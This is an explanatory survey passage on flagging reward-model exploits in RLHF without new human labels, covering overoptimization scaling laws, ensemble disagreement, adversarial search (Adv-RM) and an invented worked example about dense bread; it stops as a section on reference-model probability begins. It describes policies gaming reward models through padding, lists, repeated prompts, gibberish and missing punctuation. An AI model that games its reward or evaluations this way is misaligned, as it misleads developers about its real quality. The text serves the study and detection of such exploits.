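# Flagging reward exploits without human labels: signals, false alarms and limits

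## Reward models, exploits and flags that need no human labels

A reward model is a neural network that gives a language model's answer a numerical score that estimates how good people would judge it to be. Developers build reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which one they pick, and the developers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores. The language model being trained is called the policy, and the score it trains on is called the proxy reward because it stands in for what people want.

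The stand-in has errors. Some of the policy's high-scoring answers really are better than what it wrote before, and others score well only because the reward model overrates them. People could read the answers and sort them, but that is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for label-free signals, which need no new human judgment on the policy's answers. The main ones are disagreement among several reward models, low probability under the model that training started from, outliers in a reward model's internal features, and simple rules about length, repetition and formatting. (The reward model itself did learn from human labels. "Label-free" describes only the checking.)

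### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Much later work follows the method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The OpenAI team started with a language model fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. Such a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model usually serves as the reference model. The policy starts as a copy of it, and researchers measure the policy's changes against it. Labelers then compared pairs of summaries, about 65,000 pairs in the released dataset. The team built the reward model by adding an output layer that produces a single number to the SFT model.

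The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a person prefers $y_2$ is

$$P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, a lead of 1 point means about 73%, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all pairs, with $y^+$ the answer the labeler preferred and $y^-$ the other one.

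Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to all the scores for a given prompt changes no predicted preference (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, *Helping or Herding?*, 2023). A score of 4 on one question therefore may not mean the same as a 4 on another, and two reward models with identical preferences can give the same answer different scores. The usual remedy is to measure each score from a baseline, such as the average score of the reference model's answers.

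### Training the policy near the reference model

The policy $\pi$ then trains to earn a high proxy reward $\hat r$, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

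$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reward is subtracted for a given divergence. If an answer is 20 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model, the logarithm is about 3. At a coefficient of 0.05, the setting that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) kept for its own method, that answer loses 0.15 points of reward.

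Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty does not correct the reward model, and that it is desirable for the policy to move away from the reference model wherever the improvement is certain. The penalty takes 0.15 points from the answer in the example above whether that answer is better or only overrated.

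### Overoptimization

The first clear measurements of reward model over-optimization relied on human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with different KL coefficients against an early version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' approval fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, until the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

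Human labels are too expensive to trace in detail how answer quality changes as a model is optimized against a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized against each proxy. Proxy reward kept rising, while gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. They called this decline in gold reward as proxy reward rises overoptimization.

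They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the early gain from optimizing and $\beta$ is the rate at which that gain declines. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance all the gain is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions held when they tested it at values up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. In their experiments, a KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve and did not increase gold reward at a given distance, although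 they warned that this finding might depend on their training settings. They also cautioned against using KL divergence to measure harm, since a very small but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behavior substantially.

Later work has kept the shape and filled in the causes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model, and with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, went back to the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In a simplified model with normally distributed gold rewards they prove that the gain over the reference model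 cannot exceed

$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $s$ the standard deviation of gold reward and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving the policy further than about $\log(pM)$ buys nothing and risks overoptimization. Their measurements fit the dependence on $M$ closely. The logarithm makes data a weak lever: leaving $p$ and the constants aside, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40%. One reservation is that Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers sampled from the reference model, and they leave the training of an actual policy to future work.

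### Why the scores get worse as the policy moves

A reward model learns from a limited range of answers, and training pushes the policy outside that range. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on pairs in which the longer answer is always better. It learns to prefer longer answers, which works for those pairs but fails for answers much longer than any it has seen. This bias also occurs in practice. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

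Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model, and that more data of the same kind will not fix this. A reward model of limited capacity cannot match human preferences everywhere, so training finds the best compromise for the reference model's answers. The best compromise for the policy's answers is generally different, and even unlimited comparisons between reference answers would not find it. They show the effect in a toy problem with a two-dimensional action in place of text. They measure accuracy as the share of pairs, drawn from the current policy, that the reward model ranks the same way as the true (gold) reward. Accuracy starts high and drops quickly as the policy moves, while the true reward first improves and then worsens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, makes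 the practical point that good accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good behavior from the policy.

The decay is a tendency, and at least one recent experiment did not show it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports runs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, in which all 25,600 answers per run were checked against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps. However, the runs were short and the questions had definite answers. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so the reward gave almost no signal in those groups, and training may have pushed the policy only weakly toward the reward model's mistakes.

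### Exploits and genuine improvements

The curves above show averages over many answers, but checking individual answers requires defining an exploit for a single answer. When an answer's proxy reward is above the average of the reference model's answers to the same prompt, the answer is a genuine improvement if the gold standard also rates it above the reference model's answers. If the gold standard does not, the high score comes from an error of the reward model, and the answer is an exploit.

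An overrated answer is not necessarily an exploit. Gao and colleagues consider the case where proxy reward equals gold reward plus independent noise. If gold reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer whose proxy reward is 2 points above average has an expected gold reward 1 point above average. The reward model overrates such an answer, but the answer is still expected to be better than average.

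Researchers differ on what counts as a reward exploit. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) count an attack as a strict success only if the answer's proxy reward is above the reference answers' average and its gold reward is more than 1.96 standard deviations below their average. They describe this gold cutoff as the bottom 5% of reference answers, though for a normal distribution it would be nearer 2.5%. They adopted the strict rule because a looser one, which requires only that proxy and gold rank two answers in opposite order, was sometimes met by chance when the answers were similar. The strict rule excludes mediocre answers with high proxy scores. Neither rule can catch an answer that the gold standard also overrates. When the gold standard is a model or a hurried labeler, such answers pass as improvements.

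Training curves don't show which answers are exploits, or whether any are. Suppose that gold reward falls by 0.2 on average over 100 answers. Every answer may have become slightly worse, or 80 may have gained 0.25 each while 20 lost 2 points each. In the second case, a developer who discards the whole batch loses 80 improvements. Training reward can also rise while held-out quality falls without any exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to failures in reinforcement learning, lists several ordinary faults that cause this, including a mismatch between the prompt formats used in training and evaluation. Plotting gold reward also requires gold judgments, so a developer without new labels sees only the proxy reward rising.

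The following example and its scores are invented to illustrate the distinctions. A user asks, "Why is my bread so dense, and what should I change?" and gets four answers.

- The plain answer says, in one clear paragraph, that the dough probably did not rise for long enough, and advises waiting until it has grown by half. The reference model often writes answers like this.
- The padded answer praises the question, lists twelve possible causes under bold headings, repeats most of them, and never settles on one. The reference model writes this kind of thing too.
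- The finger-test answer has no introduction. It asks the user to press a floured finger into the dough and gives three short lines: if the dent fills at once, wait; if it fills slowly, bake; if it stays, the dough has risen too long. The reference model almost never answers in this form, and it is the most useful of the four.
- The scrambled answer is a run of baking words and approving phrases without punctuation, with a fragment of random text in the middle.

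| Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +0.8 | +0.7 | familiar, genuine improvement |
| Padded | +1.9 | −0.6 | familiar, exploit |
| Finger-test | +1.6 | +1.8 | novel, genuine improvement |
| Scrambled | +2.3 | −3.0 | novel, exploit |

The scores are in standard deviations from the reference model's average. The scrambled answer's high score is plausible, since Bukharin and colleagues found that leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. If only proxy reward counts, the policy gains most by writing more scrambled answers.

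### Flags and how to grade them

A flag marks a single answer as a suspected exploit when a signal crosses a set threshold. The false positive rate is the share of genuine improvements that are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are exploits, and it depends heavily on how common exploits are. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the signal ranks a random exploit as more suspect than a random genuine answer. A signal no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

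Suppose a signal scores two exploits, the scrambled answer (4.1) and the padded answer (0.2), and two genuine improvements, the finger-test answer (2.6) and the plain answer (0.5). A threshold of 1.96 flags the scrambled and finger-test answers and misses the padded one. One of the two genuine answers is flagged, so the false positive rate is 50%. One of the two flagged answers is an exploit, so precision is also 50%. AUROC is the share of exploit-genuine pairs in which the exploit scores higher. The scrambled answer outscores both genuine answers and the padded answer outscores neither, so AUROC is two out of four, or 0.5. At a threshold of 3, only the scrambled answer is flagged, so precision rises to 100% and the false positive rate falls to zero. AUROC is still 0.5 because it doesn't depend on the threshold. A signal with an AUROC no better than chance can therefore be useful at a strict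 threshold, and a published AUROC does not show how many good answers a particular flag will hit.

The 1.96 comes from a flag used by Bukharin and colleagues. It marks an answer when the proxy reward is above the reference average and the disagreement between two reward models is more than 1.96 standard deviations above what is normal for the reference model's answers. This kind of threshold controls how often the flag marks ordinary reference answers, but not how often it marks genuine improvements, which may look quite unlike reference answers.

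Developers can use a flag as a warning, as a penalty or as a source of negative training examples. A warning sends an answer to a person or halts a run for inspection, so a false alarm wastes somebody's time. A penalty lowers the reward during training, so a false alarm steers the policy away from a good answer. Eisenstein and colleagues tested a graded penalty with no threshold, subtracting the spread of several reward models' scores from their mean. Bukharin and colleagues used flagged answers as negative examples. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, each with a reference answer preferred over a flagged answer, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds their attack stopped working, and policies could train for three times as many steps before exploitation set in. No person checked the pairs, so if a flag had caught the finger-test answer, that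 answer would have been added as a rejected one and the next reward model would have learned to give it a lower score.

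## Disagreement among reward models

One way to check a reward model is to train several on the same comparisons and see how far apart their scores for an answer lie. Call the $K$ reward models the members of an ensemble, and let $r_k(x,y)$ be the score that member $k$ gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The ensemble disagreement is the standard deviation of the scores:

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}, \qquad \bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y).$$

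Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and another answer scores of 3.0, 1.2 and −0.6. Both answers average 1.2, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for the first and 1.8 for the second. A flag based on disagreement would mark the second answer.

The signal depends on the assumption that reward models err in different directions on kinds of answers their training comparisons don't cover. Where the comparisons do cover a kind of answer, the data constrain the models' scores, so the models agree. Elsewhere, each model's score depends on accidents of its training, such as its random initial weights. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a toy world of two rooms, where an agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The agent that supplied the training data rarely left the inner room, so the learned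 reward outside it was "largely unconstrained by the data", and single networks gave some outside positions spuriously high rewards. Averaging five networks lowered those peaks. New agents trained on a single network's reward sometimes earned almost nothing, while every new agent trained on the five-network average did at least as well as the original agent.

The assumption can fail in one important way. Write each member's score as

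$$r_k(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon_k(x,y),$$

where $r^*$ is the gold reward, $\varepsilon_k$ is the error peculiar to member $k$, and $b$ is an error that all members share. The shared error cancels when each score is compared with the average, so $u$ measures only the size of $\varepsilon$. An answer that scores well because of $b$ gets a high reward from every member and a small spread. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, model the estimated reward as the true reward plus independent noise, which amounts to setting $b$ to zero. Experiments with language models suggest that $b$ is often large.

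### Too little data and divided opinion

A reward model's prediction about a comparison can be uncertain because its training data included too few similar examples (epistemic uncertainty) or because people disagree about the comparison (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they don't resolve disagreements about taste.

A standard decomposition, which *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, also uses, separates the two. Let $p_k$ be member $k$'s probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, and $\bar p$ the average over members. Then

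$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_k(p_k)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

If every member gives 50%, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If half the members give 95% and half give 5%, the average is still 50%, but the epistemic part is 0.20 and the aleatoric part is 0.05. Only the second case gives reason to suspect an exploit, because in the first the members agree that people are evenly split.

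In theory, divided opinion should not affect the spread of reward scores. The Bradley–Terry model treats the reward as one fixed number and puts all the randomness into the labeler's choice, so *RewardUQ* counts any uncertainty about the reward as epistemic. With few labels, though, random variation in the votes also makes the scores differ. Suppose people are evenly split between two summaries and each model in the ensemble learns from its own sample of 16 votes. A typical sample has between 6 and 10 votes for the first summary. A model whose sample has 10 votes for the first summary scores it about 0.5 points above the second, and a model whose sample has 6 scores it about 0.5 points below. Their estimates of the gap differ by about one point, even though people like the summaries equally. With 1,600 votes each, the estimates would typically differ by about 0.1.

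Uncertainty estimates can also include disagreement among people by design. In one of their set-ups, Banerjee and colleagues asked a language model to represent a diverse population and rate a text's aesthetic value as a range, wider where people would disagree. They used the variance of that range as the uncertainty. A flag based on it would mark divisive writing, whether or not the writing exploited the reward.

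### Scores that differ only by a constant

Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and had each one score the same correct answer about who created Superman. The scores varied widely. This spread can reflect real disagreement, but models that agree on every comparison between answers can also produce it, because Bradley–Terry training allows all of a model's scores for a prompt to shift by a constant that differs from model to model.

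Suppose three reward models score four answers to one prompt. Answers A, B and C come from the reference model, and D comes from the policy.

| Answer | Raw scores | Raw spread | Centred scores | Centred spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, −2 | 2.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 2, −3 | 2.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| C | −1, 1, −4 | 2.5 | −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| D | 2, 2, 1 | 0.6 | 2, 0, 4 | 2.0 |

The three members give A different raw scores, but they all rank A above B and B above C, and they predict the same preference probabilities. Centring subtracts each member's average over the reference answers, which is 0 for the first member, 2 for the second and −3 for the third. This removes the spread on A, B and C. On D, the spread rises from 0.6 to 2.0, because the second member rates D no better than B while the third gives it a 98% chance of beating B. Without centring, a flag would mark A, B and C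 but miss D, the only answer the members disagree on. Using the lowest raw score as a cautious estimate doesn't help either, since it always comes from the third member.

Centring needs a few reference answers per prompt and no new labels. The alternative is to remove the freedom during training. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the loss for each pair,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

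with $\eta = 0.01$. A pair scored 3 and 1 has a sum of 4 and costs an extra 0.16. Scores of 1 and −1 predict the same preference and cost nothing extra, so training moves every member toward the version centred on zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same term in its ensembles and describes it as crucial and often overlooked, since without it the standard deviation can be large for no good reason.

The penalty acts only on training prompts. On a new prompt, each member's constant depends on how that member generalizes, so centring scores on reference answers is the safer fix for a flag. Bukharin and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over a whole dataset. This makes models with different scales comparable, but it does not remove constants that change from prompt to prompt. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually consistent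 with its source, do not have this problem.

### Different seeds, shared mistakes

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested whether reward models make different errors, and how much the variety within an ensemble depends on pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The members of most ensembles start from a single pretrained model and differ only in their later fine-tuning on preferences. The Google team pretrained five copies of T5, a text model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are factually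 consistent with the article.

The 25 models had similar accuracies on held-out data like their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they diverged when the team used them to select answers. In best-of-64 sampling on Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave its own selections an average score of 2.88, up from 0.67 for a single random summary. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave those selections 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35, which makes the gain about a quarter smaller than the first model's scores suggested. Two models from different pretraining runs picked the same best answer out of 16 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two models from the same run.

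As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. A flag based on disagreement relies on this increase as the policy moves away from the reference model.

The team then built ensembles of five reward models and optimized against their combined score. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data scored the results. The figures below are for Reddit summaries and assistant answers, using 3-billion-parameter reward models and the plain average of the members' scores.

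| Reward used to pick the answer | Reddit summaries, best of 64: win rate over the SFT model | Assistant answers, best of 32: win rate over the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Under reinforcement learning, the differences were larger, particularly for weak reward models. With the smallest models on the assistant task, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the judge's score from 1.03 to −0.35 when a single reward model supplied the reward. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble of five reward models that had different fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with five that had different pretraining seeds. Ensembles from different pretraining runs therefore delayed overoptimization without preventing it. A second judge, PaLM 2, had not been trained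 on the preference data and found more exploitation than the first. This suggests that the first judge shared some of the reward models' errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for exploits that the whole ensemble rewarded, and found them in all three tasks.

- On the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% for three of the members and for the ensemble itself.
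- On Reddit summaries, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long as before. The longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
- On news summaries, where the reward was for factual consistency, every member drove the policy toward very short summaries with few numbers in them. A vague summary contains little that could be wrong.

Reward models that share a bias can agree closely, so their disagreement may not reveal it. Suppose that three members of an ensemble have learned to add 0.050, 0.052 and 0.054 points for each word beyond 30. They score a 60-word summary at 1.50, 1.56 and 1.62. The average reward is high, but the standard deviation is only 0.06. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extend the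 same trend in the same wrong direction. They expect the same failure from any method that ignores an answer's distance from the training data.

Adding members to the ensemble doesn't reduce such errors, because it shrinks $\varepsilon$ in the average but leaves $b$ unchanged. Thomas Coste and colleagues studied ensembles with synthetic labels in the same year and were more optimistic about them. The models in both studies were small by current standards, and none of these results shows whether today's larger reward models share more or fewer of their errors. The Google team measured policies, so the false positive rate for flagging single answers remained unknown.

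### How well disagreement predicts error

Disagreement among reward models is a useful flag if the answers with a wide spread of scores are the ones the reward model gets wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Each member of their ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, but had a new random output layer and was trained on its own random half of the preference data.

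The first test was active learning, in which a signal is used to choose which comparisons people label next. If reward models disagree most where they lack knowledge, labeling those comparisons should improve them more than labeling random ones. With 4,096 labels on Reddit summaries, choosing the comparisons with the widest disagreement did not significantly beat random choice.

That failure could have had other causes, so Gleave and Irving ran a second test in which they knew the exact probability behind every label. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons, treated it as an oracle, and used its labels to train new ensembles. For each comparison, they measured the ensemble's error (the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's) and the variance among its members' predictions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 at best, with 42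 members. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in error.

Disagreement among the ensemble's members helped somewhat to identify errors, but a flag based on it would have missed many of them and marked many correct predictions. The ensemble's overall probabilities were still well calibrated, so a reward model's probabilities can roughly match how often it is right even when disagreement among its members doesn't show where it is wrong.

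Gleave and Irving blamed the shared pretrained model, which they thought left the ensemble members too similar. Google's experiments a year later partly supported this explanation. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds were more varied and more robust, but policies could still exploit them with lists and long summaries. Even with different seeds, the members had the same architecture, the same kind of pretraining text and the same preference data. Gleave and Irving's figure is limited because it comes from one task, with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, and no policy had optimized the summaries against the ensembles under test. Exploits that look unlike any training answer could be easier to spot.

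### Cheaper estimates from one model

Training five reward models from separate pretraining runs costs too much for most developers, so most recent work gets several scores from one language model. *RewardUQ* compares four such methods.

| Method | Source of the spread |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks that read the same frozen language model's representation of the answer |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small weight changes (LoRA adapters) to one language model |
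| Dropout | 20 scores from one fine-tuned model, each with a different random part of its final representation switched off |
| Bayesian linear head | a formula applied to one model's representation, with no copies |

The Bayesian head works differently from the others. Let $z$ be the list of numbers with which the language model represents a prompt and answer. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the uncertainty is

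$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I.$$

The matrix $H$ records the directions in which the training pairs differed. Suppose $z$ has two numbers, $\lambda = 1$, and 99 training pairs each differed by one unit in the first number and not at all in the second. An answer with $z = (1, 0)$ then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with $z = (0, 1)$ has an uncertainty of 1. Unlike ensemble disagreement, this estimate grows with distance from what the comparisons covered. But it has its own offset problem, because any part of $z$ that comes from the prompt alone cancels in $z^+ - z^-$, so the comparisons never constrain it and it adds uncertainty to every answer. Applying the formula to the difference in $z$ between an answer and a reference answer to the same prompt removes that part.

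*RewardUQ* tested the methods on RewardBench, a public benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Each method gave every answer a range, its score plus or minus a multiple of $u$, and a prediction counted as confident when the two answers' ranges did not overlap. A good method makes many confident correct predictions and few confident wrong ones. The Bayesian head scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that read a frozen model did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

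*RewardUQ* deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so its comparison shows which method best estimates uncertainty on ordinary benchmark answers but provides little evidence about exploits. Its advice on starting models might even make exploits harder to detect. Heads built on one reward-trained model inherit its mistakes, and an error in the shared representation is part of $b$, so variety among the heads will not expose it. No experiment in the paper tests for this.

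### Searching for disagreement

Ordinary training may produce few answers on which reward models disagree sharply. Bukharin and colleagues went looking for them with a method they call Adv-RM. They took a target reward model $R_1$ and a second reward model $R_2$, and trained a policy with reinforcement learning to write answers that the target scores highly and the second model does not. The policy's reward for an answer was

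$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T(x),\\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $T(x)$ is the average target score of the SFT model's answers to the prompt, and $C$ is a constant that makes the second line always worse than the first. The policy must first beat the SFT model in the target's eyes, and then earns more by lowering the second model's score.

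With equal weights, the search can find an answer that both models rate highly and one rates higher still, and such an answer may well be good. Bukharin and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, so their search mostly favors answers that the second model rates very low. They applied their 1.96 threshold to $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ and paired each flagged answer, as the rejected one, with an SFT answer whose target score was above average.

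No person labeled these pairs, so the team checked in three ways whether the rejected answers were really bad. In a synthetic setting, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard for 8-billion-parameter targets. Under the strict rule, which requires gold reward far below the SFT average, 92.9% of attacks on 128 training prompts and all attacks on held-out prompts succeeded. For three leading public reward models, four human annotators compared 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models judged pairs for 128 prompts. The human and language-model checks used the looser rule, which requires the target and the judge to rank the two answers in opposite order.

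| Target reward model | Typical exploit | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | no punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

According to the human verdicts, up to a fifth of the automatic labels for the two Nemotron models would be wrong or arbitrary. The hit rate also depends on the judge. On the 70-billion-parameter model's exploits, Llama 405B's verdicts matched the human ones so rarely that the method would have looked like a failure with Llama 405B as the judge. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the exploits fool language-model judges too.

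The exploits differed between target models. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, and attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly. At least for this kind of nonsense, reward models make mistakes on different inputs, which the disagreement signal depends on.

When the team gave the two reward models equal weight, strict success fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. Plain disagreement combined with a high reward was therefore a poor guide to bad answers in that experiment, and most of the success came from the second reward model's low scores. The team also found that the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary SFT answers and −0.70 on the answers that the search had found. They concluded that disagreement carries information about quality when it is high and almost none when it is low, and that subtracting it from the reward during training would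 mostly add noise. The paper uses one symbol for both the plain standard deviation and the weighted gap $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, so it is unclear which of them the correlations describe. If it is the weighted gap, the −0.70 mainly confirms that the second reward model gives low scores to nonsense.

These hit rates do not carry over to a flag on ordinary training. The search produces exploits on purpose, so nearly everything it finds is one. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the target for three times the optimal length, under 3% of its answers met the strict rule, and many of those were good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are exploits, and a flag catches 27 of them but also marks 5% of the sound answers, or about 49. Only 36% of its flags would be right.

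Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 of the answers it found made the final policy worse, probably because they resemble one another. Like any ensemble method, Adv-RM also misses answers that every reward model overrates.

### The four bread answers

The answers to the question about dense bread show where the signal works. Suppose a developer has three reward models from different pretraining runs and trains the policy on the first one's score, which is the proxy reward. The scores below are invented and centred on the reference model's answers. For those answers, the spread averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The last column gives the number of standard deviations between each answer's spread and that average.

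| Answer | Scores of the three models | Spread | Distance from normal | Flag above 1.96 | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8, 1.2, 0.0 | 0.61 | 0.5 | no | +0.7 |
| Padded | 1.9, 1.7, 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.2 | no | −0.6 |
| Finger-test | 1.6, −1.2, 0.9 | 1.46 | 2.6 | yes | +1.8 |
| Scrambled | 2.3, −1.6, −0.7 | 2.04 | 4.1 | yes | −3.0 |

The flag catches the scrambled answer because only the first model has the quirk that rewards it. It misses the padded answer, which has the smallest spread of the four answers, because all three models were trained on the same comparisons and learned that long answers with bold headings tend to win. More models trained on those comparisons would probably score it highly too.

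The finger-test answer is a false alarm, because it is the best of the four. Few training comparisons contained an answer in that form, so the models had little data for scoring it, and one of them gave it a low score. The spread in its scores reflects real epistemic uncertainty, which is what the signal is defined to measure.

Adv-RM's weighted gap flags different answers depending on which model provides the second score. With $\lambda = 10$ and the second model providing it, the finger-test answer gets 1.6 + 12 = 13.6 and the scrambled answer gets 18.3, so both look suspect next to the plain answer at −11.2. With the third model instead, the scrambled answer gets 9.3 and the finger-test answer gets −7.4, so the finger-test answer is no longer falsely flagged. The padded answer scores below −8 either way.

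## Low probability under the reference model

Checking an answer's probability under the reference model takes less compute than measuring ensemble disagreement, which needs several reward models. If the reference model would almost never write an answer, that answer is probably unlike the comparisons the reward model was trained on, so there is some reason to doubt its high score. But the three common measures of how improbable an answer is can rank the same answers in opposite orders.

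### Three measures of improbability

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a probability that depends on the text before it. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its $T$ tokens:

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

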